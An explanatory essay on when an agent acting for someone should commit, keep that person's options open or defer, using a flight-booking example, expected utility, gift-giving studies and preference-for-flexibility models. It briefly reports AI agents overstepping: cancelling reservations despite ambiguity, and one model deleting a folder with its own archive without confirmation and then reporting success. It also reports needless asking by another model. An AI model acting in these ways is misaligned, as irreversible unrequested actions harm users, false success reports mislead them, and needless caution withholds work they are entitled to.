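# When an agent acting for someone should decide, and when it should keep that person's options open

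## What can an agent do when it does not know what someone wants?

An agent is a person or system that acts on behalf of someone else, whom lawyers and economists call the principal. A travel agent acts for a customer, an estate agent acts for a seller, and AI systems now book flights, buy goods and edit or delete files for their users. Agents often have to act without knowing exactly what the principal wants. The instruction may leave out an important detail, or the principal may be out of reach or still undecided.

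The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship of trust in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) contrasts agents with trustees and similar figures, who judge for themselves what is best for the beneficiary. An agent is more like an extension of the principal. The principal can send new instructions while the work is under way, and the agent has to interpret each instruction as the principal would wish at the moment of acting. The agent may act well after receiving an instruction, and by then the principal may want something else.

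Computer scientists use the word "agent" more loosely. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by processing large amounts of it, and a language-model agent is such a program with tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or a means of payment. According to *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses each action based on its goal, the history so far and any stored memory. The action looks something up or changes something outside the program. The result is added to the history, and the agent chooses again.

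### Commit, preserve options or defer

Suppose an assistant, human or AI, has to book Ana's ticket home from a work trip but does not know whether she wants to fly on Friday or Saturday. It can commit, which means making a specific choice that is hard or impossible to undo, such as buying a fixed ticket for Friday. It can preserve options by buying a ticket, usually at a higher fare, that lets Ana switch between the two days later. Or it can defer, which means leaving the decision to her, either by asking which day she wants or by buying nothing until she says.

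*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that can offer help without a complete instruction, divides an agent's choices differently, into staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Staying silent and asking are both forms of deferring, while assisting means offering information or a draft that the user can turn down. The scheme has no separate category for buying a changeable ticket, which counts as acting just as buying a fixed one does, although the two purchases are very different for Ana. It does account fully for the value of staying silent, which lets an agent keep observing and step in later.

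### Belief and expected utility

To compare these moves the assistant needs a belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the different things Ana may want. Decision theorists often understand probability in this way, as a measure of how confident someone is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The assistant also needs a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how strongly Ana prefers it. The expected utility of an action is then the average of the utilities it may lead to, each weighted by its probability:

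EU(action) = Σ (probability of an outcome × utility of that outcome)

Under the theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands, the outcomes would rank in the same order. But leaving the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so the walker should leave it at home. An agent that knows only how its principal ranks the outcomes may therefore choose wrongly, because it also needs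 to know how much the principal prefers one outcome to another.

Ana's assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to Friday and 0.4 to Saturday. A ticket for the right day is worth 100 to her, and one for the wrong day is worth 20 because it gets her home at a bad time.

| The assistant buys | Ana wants Friday (0.6) | Ana wants Saturday (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed Friday ticket | 100 | 20 | 68 |
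| A fixed Saturday ticket | 20 | 100 | 52 |

If the assistant must commit, it should choose Friday, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. An assistant that knew which day Ana wanted would always buy the right ticket, worth 100. Not knowing therefore reduces the expected value to Ana by 32. On any one trip, she has a 0.6 chance of getting the ticket she wanted and a 0.4 chance of getting one worth 80 less to her.

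How much a person loses from the agent's doubt also depends on the stakes. If a wrong-day ticket had been worth 90 to Ana instead of 20, she would have lost only 4 from the same doubt. Sometimes doubt causes no loss. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group choosing an apartment when one comparison between apartments is missing. If the same apartment comes out best whichever way that comparison goes, the agent can take it without asking. The paper's rule is to act when some action is acceptable under every preference the principal might have, and to ask when each possible preference has an acceptable action but no single action suits them all. Under this rule, the agent should ask Ana if the two fixed tickets are the only options.

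The rule is limited because it does not use probabilities. The assistant would have to ask Ana even if Friday were 99 per cent certain. If it maximised expected utility instead, it could buy without asking when the trouble of answering would outweigh the small remaining risk of a mistake.

### Irreversibility

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, calls a decision irreversible if it commits resources or creates costs that nobody can later recover or reverse, and adds that irreversibility has many degrees. Farmers who clear a primary forest cannot bring it back, but a similar-looking secondary forest may grow in its place. Airline tickets also range from ones the airline will exchange for a small fee to ones it will not exchange at all.

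When a mistake is easy to correct, acting on a guess is much less risky. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates how much asking a question would improve its next action. In one version of a question-answering test, the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, and the assistant often estimated that asking first would be no better than answering immediately and accepting the correction. But a wrong answer in that test meant little more than some extra reading for the user, so the result does not apply to mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the user's only copy of a file.

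*Designing for Doubt (2026)* makes the same distinction between chatbots and agents. When a chatbot misunderstands its user, it produces bad text, which the user can spot and ignore. An agent with tools can act on the same misunderstanding and make a change that nobody can undo. In a task with many steps, an early change of this kind also limits the corrections available later.

Even when a decision is irreversible, delaying it brings a gain only if someone will learn something in the meantime, according to the OECD chapter. If Ana will be just as unsure about the day next week, the assistant may as well buy now. Delay can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD's example of climate policy, holding back avoids spending that nobody can recover but lets warming continue. For Ana, the Friday flight may sell out while the assistant waits for her reply.

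### What Ana knows and what she does not know yet

Suppose Ana chose a day last week but forgot to tell the assistant. Asking her one short question raises the expected value of the ticket from 68 to 100, minus any loss from interrupting her.

Suppose instead that Ana is in a negotiation that may end on Friday afternoon or run into the night, and she will not find out which until Friday. If the assistant asks her today, she can only say that it will probably end in the afternoon, which the assistant already believed, so a fixed ticket is still worth 68. A ticket she can change would help her, as would waiting to book until the negotiation ends, provided there are still seats.

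The probabilities, the utilities and the expected value of committing are the same in both situations, so the assistant can't use them to work out which one it is in. It also needs a belief about whether Ana knows what she wants. If it wrongly assumes that she has decided, it may press her until she says "Friday, I suppose", and then buy a fixed ticket based on a guess no better than its own. If it wrongly assumes that she is undecided, it may pay extra for a changeable ticket when it could have texted her to ask.

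*AcCoRD (2026)*, a test of how well AI agents work with simulated users, distinguishes the two cases within a single booking. A user asks for a flight to New York but forgets to give the dates, which the agent can get by asking. The same user may realise they need checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it. The test treats this as a preference that did not exist at the start and so could not be discovered by asking directly.

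*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) makes a similar point about shopping. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can state a size and a budget, but may have no answer when asked about lug depth, which affects what terrain the boots can safely handle. Borrowing from the economics of information, the paper sorts product features by what a person needs in order to form a preference. A question is enough for some features, while others require examples and still others require an explanation.

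In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The researchers asked each person about ten features, and the person could answer or request examples or a technical explanation. Every participant requested help on at least one feature. Participants then gave a preference in 85 per cent of cases where they had asked for examples, and in 75 per cent where they had asked for an explanation. The study is small, and a preference stated when someone is asked a second time may not last. Still, it is decent evidence that many people cannot simply say what they want when asked.

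It also shows that "not yet" can describe two situations. The boot buyer lacks information that an agent could supply immediately. Ana is waiting for the negotiation to end, and nothing her assistant explains will make that happen sooner. Some cases are mixed. If the assistant mentions that the Saturday flight lands after midnight, Ana may find that she wants to fly on Friday however the talks go.

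Some of the information an agent lacks is about the world, and it can find this without asking the principal. Ana's assistant should look up whether Friday's flight has seats, because asking her would waste her time. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle retail and airline customers, and found that 89.1 per cent concerned facts about the world and 10.9 per cent concerned the user. Their system generates several versions of the user's goal and compares the actions that would follow from each. It asks the user if the versions call for different actions, and checks the records if the next action is unclear even under a single version.

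The 89 per cent figure probably reflects customer service more than delegation in general. The method also assumes, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do, that the user has a fixed goal from the start, which is hidden from the agent. That assumption fits Ana when she has forgotten to mention the day, but not when she is in the middle of her negotiation.

### Why this matters for AI agents

People are starting to let agents make real purchases for them. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) described in September an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. But *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reported in November that United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking flights for people.

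Agents also make many choices that their users never see. In an analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

Some agents commit too readily. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for a customer called Sophia Silva. The search displayed one reservation but reported that two matched the name. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs on such tasks. The newest Claude and GPT models looked at the other record every time and never went ahead. But their caution depended on a visible sign of ambiguity. When the search displayed one match and gave no hint of another, even these models acted in at least 93 per cent of runs.

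*AgentAbstain (2026)* describes a failure by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was told to archive one file and then delete everything in a documents folder. It deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation, and reported success.

Needless caution is also a failure. In the tests behind *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 321 of 4,320 decisions wrong, and in 303 of those it already had enough information to act.

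One safeguard is to have the agent get the person's approval before every payment. On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Mastercard and two other companies announced a live trial in which an AI agent found, booked and paid for an airline ticket, as FinWave Japan reported in *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The user approved the exact booking and price beforehand, and the payment system would have blocked any transaction that did not match. This check would catch a Friday ticket if Ana had already settled on Saturday. If she were still waiting for her negotiation to end, she would have to approve a ticket without knowing which day she needed to fly.

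## What do gifts show about choosing for someone else?

Someone who buys a present chooses for another person while knowing only some of what that person likes. The giver can commit by buying a particular sweater, preserve the recipient's options by giving cash, or defer by asking what the recipient wants. Economists and psychologists have studied all three, often by asking recipients what their presents were worth to them, so their studies give a fairly direct measure of how well people choose for each other.

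### How much value gifts lose

In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) compared what givers spent on presents for Yale students with what the presents were worth to the students. If a sweater costs $50 but its recipient would have been just as happy with $40 in cash, $10 of the giver's spending didn't benefit her. Economists call this a deadweight loss, a loss to one person with no matching gain to anyone else.

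In January 1993, 86 economics students estimated what their friends and family had paid for all their holiday presents, and how much they themselves would pay for the same things if they did not have them. In March, 58 students valued their gifts one by one, naming the amount of cash they would like exactly as much as each gift. Waldfogel told both groups to ignore sentimental value. Students who had exchanged a gift valued what they got for it instead.

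Students who said what they would pay for their presents valued them at 66 per cent of the price on average, while those who said how much cash they would like equally well valued them at 87 per cent. People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel expected the true figure to be in between. He concluded that holiday giving destroyed between a tenth and a third of the gifts' value. The students came from rich families, but the loss did not vary with family income.

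It did vary with the giver, as the answers from March show:

| Giver | Average value of non-cash gifts, as a percentage of price | Percentage of gifts that were cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 98.8 | 6.1 |
| Partner | 91.7 | 0 |
| Parent | 86.5 | 9.6 |
| Sibling | 86.2 | 5.8 |
| Aunt or uncle | 64.4 | 14.3 |
| Grandparent | 62.9 | 42.3 |

The low figures for grandparents, aunts and uncles are more reliable than those for partners and friends. Partners gave only eight of these gifts, and two gifts that students valued at more than three times their price raised the average for friends. The grandparents, aunts and uncles probably knew less about what a student wanted.

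But being close to someone does not guarantee a good choice. Principe and Eisenhauer (2009), in *Gift-giving and deadweight loss*, surveyed 105 students at a university near Niagara Falls and found that presents from girlfriends lost 24 per cent of their value, twice as much as presents from grandparents. Presents from boyfriends lost only 4 per cent. These averages come from small numbers of gifts.

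Waldfogel explained the pattern of cash gifts using expected utility. A giver who plans to spend an amount c does not know what value g the recipient will put on the gift. If the giver cares only about the recipient's utility, cash is the better choice when

U(c) > Σ (probability of g × U(g))

Suppose a giver has $50 to spend, and a present is equally likely to be worth $80 or $20 to the recipient. Its average value is $50, the same as the cash. But if the recipient's utility is the square root of the dollar value, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The present then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √80 + 0.5 × √20, or about 6.7, while the cash has a utility of √50, or about 7.1. The present is only as good for the recipient as $45 in cash. A giver therefore has reason to choose cash if the present would be worth little on average, or if its value is very uncertain and the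 recipient dislikes risk. Grandparents, whose presents lost the most value, were also by far the most likely to give cash.

In this model, a giver can't do better than giving cash if the recipient already knows every available product and how much she would like it, because the best possible gift is what she would have bought with the money. To do better, the giver must know something she doesn't, for example that a book she would love exists.

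### Why other studies found a gain

A 1996 study by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway reached the opposite conclusion. They questioned graduate students and staff at Harvard and members of the public, and found that presents were worth 214 per cent of their price on average, according to Principe and Eisenhauer. The American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015) reports a median of only 111 per cent for people interviewed in train stations and airports. A few very high valuations probably pulled the average up.

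The wording of the question also mattered. Solnick and Hemenway thought that "indifferent" was too technical for the public, so they asked how much money would have made people "equally happy". In 2000 Bradley Ruffle and Orit Tykocinski compared the two wordings and found that people valued their gifts significantly more highly when the question mentioned happiness. They inferred that the phrase had led people to think more favourably of their presents.

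Solnick and Hemenway had also asked each person about only three gifts. Waldfogel replied that people would tend to pick their favourites, and that some might have counted sentimental value despite the instructions. His own follow-up survey found an average loss of 7 per cent.

Critics also suggested that the economics students in Waldfogel's original survey might have given low valuations because they thought economic theory required it. In *WTP vs. WTA*, Bauer and Schmidt (2012) compared how economics students and other students valued Christmas presents. The economics students' valuations were somewhat lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this explanation has little support.

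John List and Jason Shogren (1998) used real money instead of a hypothetical question. They asked 36 students to bring their presents to a laboratory and offered to buy the presents in an auction. The students valued them at between 121 and 135 per cent of what they had cost. An auction gives people a reason to answer carefully, but anyone who sells a present loses its sentimental value. The students also named selling prices, which tend to be higher than buying prices. The high prices may therefore reflect attachment to the presents more than how well the givers chose.

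A gift may be worth more to the recipient than it cost and still be a poor choice, because people often value their own purchases above the price too. It is therefore more useful to compare an agent's choice with what the principal would have chosen than with its price. Principe and Eisenhauer report that Waldfogel made this comparison in 2005 and found that, per dollar spent, people valued gifts 10 to 18 per cent less than things they had bought for themselves.

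Most of the later surveys found a loss smaller than a third, and economists still disagree about whether it exists. According to the American Economic Association, 17 per cent of 45 economists agreed that specific presents are inefficient compared with cash, and a slim majority disagreed.

### Cash, gift cards and limited flexibility

Principe and Eisenhauer found that presents lost just over 7 per cent of their market price on average and gift cards just over 14 per cent. The cards lost more even though a typical gift card lets the recipient choose within one shop, which is less choice than cash gives but more than a present does.

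They had taken more care over prices than earlier researchers. Their students estimated what each gift had cost, then checked by asking the giver, visiting a shop or looking online. The estimates were only 1 per cent too high on average, so wrong guesses about prices probably do not explain the earlier results either. The survey covered 437 presents but only 32 gift cards.

A much larger set of sales suggests a similar loss on gift cards. In *Gift Cards*, Offenberg (2007) collected data on 2,002 eBay sales between February and June 2004. Sellers accepted an average of 15 per cent less than the card's balance, and selling costs took about another 5 per cent. People who sell a card probably value it less than those who keep it, which would make this estimate too high. But in a survey of 103 internet users, fewer than 39 per cent knew that they could sell gift cards, so many people who would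 have accepted such a discount may never have tried to sell.

One reason a gift card can do worse than a present is that a $50 card is almost never worth more than $50 to the recipient, unless it introduces a shop that the recipient would like but did not know. A well-chosen present can be worth much more than it cost. In Principe and Eisenhauer's survey, event tickets were worth 150 per cent of their price on average and computers 126 per cent, although neither gain was statistically significant. Such gains partly offset the losses on books and clothes, while gift cards had few gains to offset their losses.

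How much value a card loses on resale also depends on what the shop sells. On eBay, cards for the hardware chain Home Depot sold for 11 per cent below their stored value and cards for Wal-Mart for 13 per cent below, while cards for Express, a clothing chain, sold for 25 per cent below. Offenberg found smaller discounts for chains with larger shops, which usually stock more kinds of goods, and for chains with more branches.

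Her explanation is that a restriction does no harm if it does not change what someone buys. Someone who regularly spends $100 at Target loses nothing by receiving a $50 Target card instead of cash, because the card frees $50 of her own money for other things. Someone who would never have shopped there gets much less from it. A large card is more likely than a small one to exceed what the recipient would have spent in the shop anyway. The cards on eBay held $192 on average, compared with about $42 for the average gift card Americans bought.

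The value of a menu, meaning a set of options from which someone will choose later, depends on how likely it is to contain something that person will want. The number of options is a poor guide to that value. A clothing shop may stock thousands of items and still have nothing the recipient wants.

Recipients also have to use a card to benefit from it, and some never do. Offenberg cites an estimate that about 10 per cent of cards go unused. Some cards expire or lose money to fees. *Overly Specific Gift Giving*, an unpublished draft by Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2015), describes a survey about Christmas gift cards. Twenty weeks after the holiday, 18 per cent of recipients had not used their card, but only 3 per cent of givers thought the card they gave was still unused. People also took longer to use cards that covered fewer kinds of products, which givers did not expect.

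People may give gift cards mainly when they have no idea what to buy. In those cases a present might lose more than 14 per cent, so this evidence doesn't prove that someone who was going to give a card should buy a present instead. Cash would avoid the card's restriction. Offenberg suggests giving cash with a note recommending a shop if the gift is large and the giver does not know the recipient's tastes well.

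### Why givers choose too narrowly

Steffel and colleagues asked 294 students to imagine either giving a birthday gift to a close friend or receiving one from a close friend. They chose between a Visa gift card that works in any shop and a card for the recipient's favourite clothes shop. Sixty-five per cent of givers chose the clothes shop card, but only 26 per cent of recipients did. The Visa card would also work in that shop, so a recipient would give up very little by having it.

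In another experiment, givers wrongly expected their friend to prefer the card for the favourite shop. On a scale from 1 to 7, they predicted that their friend would rate that card at 6.1 and the Visa card at 5.3, but recipients rated them at 5.6 and 6.0. It is therefore unlikely that givers knew their friend would prefer the Visa card and chose the narrower one anyway because it seemed more thoughtful.

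The University of Cincinnati's *Three Steps to Better Gift Card Giving* (2014) suggests that the mistake happens because people tend to explain what others do by their personality and what they do themselves by the situation. Someone buying for a friend who loves sport therefore thinks of a sports shop. Even if the friend does love sport, they may need something else this month.

To test this explanation, Steffel and colleagues asked people how they would choose presents for a friend or suggest presents for themselves. Givers paid more attention than recipients to the recipient's personality. They also seemed to pay less attention to what the recipient currently wanted or needed, but this difference disappeared when the analysis included participants who had failed a comprehension check. The evidence that givers think too much about personality is therefore stronger than the evidence that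 they neglect current wants.

A further experiment tested a remedy based on this difference. It asked 208 people to think of a close friend and write about either the friend's personality or the friend's current wants and needs. They then rated which card they would give, from 1 for the favourite shop to 7 for the Visa card. Those who wrote about personality averaged 4.0, and those who wrote about wants and needs averaged 4.8. This modest improvement still left givers less keen on the Visa card than recipients in similar experiments, who averaged about 5.2.

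Imagining oneself as the recipient did not help. When 343 students imagined both giving and receiving a gift card, they preferred the Visa card for themselves and the narrower card for their friend, regardless of which role they imagined first. Asking what the friend needs now seems to work better than asking "what would I want?"

Givers were also more likely to choose the narrow card for a romantic partner than for a friend, although recipients preferred the Visa card equally in both cases. This may help explain why the girlfriends in Principe and Eisenhauer's survey did so badly.

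A suggestion may lead recipients to claim a gift later, even when they are free to ignore it. Steffel and colleagues analysed 9,359 gifts sent through Giftly, a service that transfers money along with an optional suggestion about how to spend it. Recipients took about 41 days on average to claim gifts with a specific suggestion and 33 days to claim those without. This result counts slightly against Offenberg's advice to give cash with a note, which is very similar to a Giftly gift. But the researchers did not assign the suggestions, so people who added them may have differed from those who did not in ways that affected the delay.

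In most of the experiments, people imagined a gift rather than giving one, and in many they could choose only between two cards. Steffel and Le Boeuf's published study, *Overindividuation in gift giving*, supports the broader point that givers personalise too much. In its six experiments, people buying for several recipients often passed over a gift that one recipient would have liked better, to give everyone something different. They did this even when the recipients would never compare their presents.

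### Gifts that people have asked for

Steffel, through Northeastern University, advises givers to ask people what they want. But givers often ignore the answer. Across five studies, *Give them what they want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011) found that recipients appreciated gifts they had asked for more than unrequested ones. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both equally, because they thought an unrequested gift would seem more considerate than it did.

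One study compared people's answers about real wedding presents from the couple's registry with answers about presents that guests had thought of themselves (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011). In another, people imagined a birthday present between spouses, one of whom had given the other a list of ideas.

*Are the best gifts surprises or things the recipient specifically asks for?* reproduces the study's abstract, which also reports ways the result changed. Givers became more willing to follow a request when the recipient named one gift instead of a list. Recipients appreciated money even more than a gift they had requested, though givers expected the opposite. People seem to value being able to choose later even after they have said what they want.

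These findings need some caution because questions have arisen about the data in other papers by Gino. Several of her co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors, which collects information about where the data in all of her joint papers came from. The project doesn't check the answers co-authors submit, so it can't settle whether any particular result is reliable.

Other researchers have found in experiments on gift registries that givers depart from requests. In the McCombs School of Business' *Why Your Close Friends Don’t Buy You What You Want*, the marketing researcher Susan Broniarczyk reports that close friends were more likely than distant ones to buy something that was not on the registry. She says they wanted to show how well they knew the recipient, rather than to find a better present.

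### What applies to an agent with no affection to show

People can have good reasons to give an inefficient present. *Gifts as Economic Signals and Social Symbols* (Camerer, 1988) uses a mathematical model in which gifts signal how much the giver intends to invest in a relationship. An inefficient gift can be the better signal because someone who did not expect the relationship to last would have little reason to accept the waste. Cash, or exactly what the recipient asked for, may give them what they want without showing any commitment.

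In *The non-monetary nature of gifts*, Prendergast and Stole (2001) model a different signal, in which a giver uses a present to show how well they know the recipient's tastes. Cash cannot show this because anyone can give it.

An agent booking a hotel or ordering printer paper doesn't benefit its principal by showing affection, so it should have less reason than a friend to depart from a clear request. The main objection to Waldfogel's method is that it leaves out sentimental value, which makes his figures a doubtful measure of what presents are worth. But that omission makes them more relevant to someone choosing a hotel for a client.

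Prendergast and Stole's signal may partly remain. A company that sells a personal assistant wants customers to believe the assistant knows them well, and a surprising, personal choice could impress them more than an obvious one. According to Carnegie Mellon University, research by Jeff Galak and colleagues found that givers want to "wow" people when they open a present, while recipients care more about how useful it will be over time. If a company judges its assistant by users' reactions right after a purchase, it may reward choices that impress them at first but serve them badly later.

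AI agents could also make the mistake of relying on stable traits. An agent might book a Sichuan restaurant because someone's long purchase record shows that she likes spicy food, even though tonight she is taking a client who can't eat chilli. The gift experiments tested people, so they do not show that AI agents make this mistake. But an agent can guard against it with little effort by checking, before it commits, what the person needs on this occasion as well as what she usually likes.

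The advantage of cash is harder to apply to agents, because Waldfogel's comparison does not count the time a recipient spends deciding how to use the money. Principe and Eisenhauer mention work by Todd Kaplan and Bradley Ruffle, who argue that a present can be efficient if the giver knows more about products and where to find them, because it saves the recipient a search. People often use an agent solely to avoid that search. If a travel agent returned a customer's money and recommended a hotel, the customer would still have most of the work to do.

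An agent sometimes has to choose between money and something like a gift card. Suppose it cancels a hotel booking and can take either a $180 refund or a $200 credit with the same chain. The credit is larger, but it may expire, and it is worth little to someone who will not stay with that chain again. When comparing the two, the agent should consider the principal's likely plans and the chance that the credit will go unused. Unlike a grandparent who mails a gift card, the agent can keep a record of the credit and apply it to the next suitable booking.

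## How much is it worth to keep a person's options open?

Ana's assistant can pay an extra 15 for a changeable ticket that lets her fly on either day. It can also wait until she knows when her negotiation will end, but by then fares will have risen by 25. These costs are on the same scale as before, where a ticket for the right day is worth 100 and one for the wrong day is worth 20. Either way she flies on the right day, so the changeable ticket is worth 100 − 15 = 85 and waiting is worth 100 − 25 = 75. A fixed Friday ticket is worth 68.

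The changeable ticket is therefore the best choice. This calculation follows a general method that economists developed for people who keep options open for themselves.

### Choosing between menus

Suppose a diner is choosing a restaurant for tonight and doesn't know whether she will want steak or salad. One restaurant serves only steak, another serves only salad and a third serves both. She may prefer the third because she is unsure. If she knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much to her as its best dish, and the third restaurant would be no better than whichever of the others served that dish.

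Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu first and an item from it later. He asked when their choices between menus fit the idea that they are uncertain about their future tastes. Apart from requiring that a person can rank all the menus consistently, his answer has two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
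- If adding some items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one does not improve that either.

Kreps proved that if a person's ranking meets these conditions, there is a list of possible future tastes, with a utility for each item under each taste, such that she ranks every menu A by

V(A) = Σ over tastes s of (the highest utility of any item in A under taste s)

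Suppose the diner may be hungry or may want something light. If she is hungry, steak has a utility of 10 and salad 4. If she wants something light, steak has a utility of 2 and salad 6. Adding up the utility of her best choice in each case gives 10 + 2 = 12 for the steak restaurant, 4 + 6 = 10 for the salad restaurant, and 10 + 6 = 16 for the restaurant with both. Suppose each restaurant adds a soup with a utility of 3 in either case. The steak menu's value rises to 13, because soup is better than steak when she wants something light. The menu with both dishes gains nothing, because she would always choose steak or salad over soup. The value of an extra option therefore depends on what is already on the menu.

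Later economists gave each taste a probability, so a menu's value became an expected utility. A ticket that covers both days gives Ana 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 before the fee. A fixed Friday ticket is a menu with one item and is still worth 68.

The same reasoning applies to groceries. *Flexibility in Consumer Purchasing for Uncertain Future Tastes* uses a mathematical model to show that a shopper buying several units of a product may do better with an assortment than with several of her favourite, because she can later choose whichever suits the occasion. She may save the one she would most enjoy today for a day when she expects to enjoy it more. Some options run out when people use them, so using one now means giving up the chance to use it later.

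### Are some wants more likely, or just stronger?

Kreps's original formula has no probabilities, and nobody can recover them from choices between menus alone. Those choices can't show whether a taste matters because it is likely or because the person would care a lot about getting the right item if she had it. Sadowski (2013) proves this in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. If you replace the probability of each taste with any other positive probability, and multiply the utilities under that taste by the old probability divided by the new one, the two changes cancel out and every menu keeps its value.

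Applied to Ana, this means that two quite different descriptions of her lead to the same choices:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she needs Friday | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| If she needs Friday: value of a Friday ticket, Saturday ticket | 100, 20 | 120, 24 |
| If she needs Saturday: value of a Friday ticket, Saturday ticket | 20, 100 | 16, 80 |
| Expected value of a fixed Friday ticket | 68 | 68 |
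| Expected value of a fixed Saturday ticket | 52 | 52 |
| Expected value of a ticket for either day, before the fee | 100 | 100 |

Someone who saw only which tickets Ana bought could not tell whether she thought Friday was more likely, or thought the days equally likely but cared more about getting home on time on a Friday.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, show how to use Ana's later choices to separate how likely she is to need each day from how much each day matters to her. If she often travels on changeable tickets and flies on Friday 60 per cent of the time, the probability that she will need Friday is 0.6. Her choices between tickets then show how much each day matters to her. Both kinds of evidence are needed, because how often she flies on Friday does not show how bad it would have been to fly on the wrong day. The method assumes that she expects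 to need each day as often as she actually does.

Sadowski's solution uses only the choice of menus, but lets the menu depend on a public event. In his example, a retailer agrees with a supplier today on the quantities she may order tomorrow. By then, she will know whether demand for her goods is high or low. The supplier won't know this, but both will know whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can offer different quantities depending on consumer confidence.

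Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and the retailer is considering an improvement that helps her only when demand is high. If the improvement is worth twice as much to her under high confidence as under low confidence, high demand must be twice as likely under high confidence, because the improvement itself is the same in both cases. If a similar comparison shows that low demand is half as likely under high confidence, the probability of high demand is two thirds under high confidence and one third under low confidence. The method requires knowing how likely high confidence is, and it fails if confidence is unrelated to demand.

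### Choosing a menu for someone else

A person choosing for her future self does not have to separate how likely she is to want an option from how strongly she would want it, since only the product of the two affects her decision. But an agent usually learns about them from different evidence and can get one right and the other wrong. The assistant may know from Ana's past trips that she flies home on Friday 60 per cent of the time, yet not know how much flying on the wrong day would cost her. If it would cost her only 10, paying 15 for the right to change the ticket would be a mistake.

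The value of flexibility also depends on who makes the later choice. Kreps's formula counts the best item under each taste, which assumes that the person choosing from the menu knows her taste by then and acts on it. This holds if Ana changes the ticket herself. But if the assistant keeps control of the booking and never finds out which day she needs, a second available day is worth nothing to her. So an agent that pays for flexibility has to either tell the principal about it or make sure to find out what she wants in time to use it.

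Even when the principal chooses for herself, an agent can leave out an option she will want. Ana's assistant may consider only Friday and Saturday when the talks could also continue on Monday. Ahn and Sarver model a person who completely overlooks some of her future tastes. She will not pay to include an option that only an overlooked taste would make attractive, but she will sometimes choose it if it is available. Similarly, if Ana regularly uses options that the assistant would not have paid for, its list of what she might want is probably incomplete. If she never uses the options it buys, it may be planning for needs she doesn't have, although it would take many trips to rule out that she has those needs only rarely.

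When an agent chooses the menu for someone else, it is also less safe to assume that a larger menu is never worse. People sometimes prefer fewer options, for example to avoid temptation, and the agent may not know when its principal does.

### Do people pay for flexibility?

Dean and McNeill (2014), in their own *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested these ideas with 239 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The task was to add pairs of three-digit numbers, in sessions of up to 15 minutes. There were three main contracts:

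- The Low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct answers.
- The High contract paid $0.40 for 50 correct answers.
- The Flex contract let the worker do either.

Workers could also stop without reaching a target and earn nothing for that session. A worker who did not know how willing she would be to do 50 sums in the next session had a reason to want the Flex contract.

Each person first worked one session under each contract, in random order. They then chose between pairs of contracts for a fourth session. Each pair appeared on eleven lines, most of which added a different cash bonus to one of the contracts. Someone who chose Flex when the other contract came with an extra cent was in effect paying at least a cent for flexibility. The researchers picked one line at random and carried out the choice the person had made on it, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

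Many workers answered carelessly. Some turned down a $0.50 bonus, which was more than any contract could pay. Dean and McNeill removed people who failed such checks, which left 124. Of these, 35 per cent paid to have Flex instead of Low and also instead of High. If people had ranked the contracts at random, but consistently, only 17 per cent would have done so. Another 32 per cent wanted one of the targets but would not pay to add the other, and 19 per cent had no strict preference. Just 6 per cent paid for a contract with fewer options, and the remaining 9 per cent gave inconsistent answers.

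The researchers also offered versions in which the lower target was 15, 10 or 5 sums. Across all four versions, 48 per cent of people paid for flexibility at least once. The paper's summary uses this figure, but 35 per cent is a safer estimate, because a person with four chances to show a preference is more likely to show one by mistake. On average, people would pay 3.9 cents to add the 20-sum target to the High contract, and 5.4 cents to add the 5-sum target.

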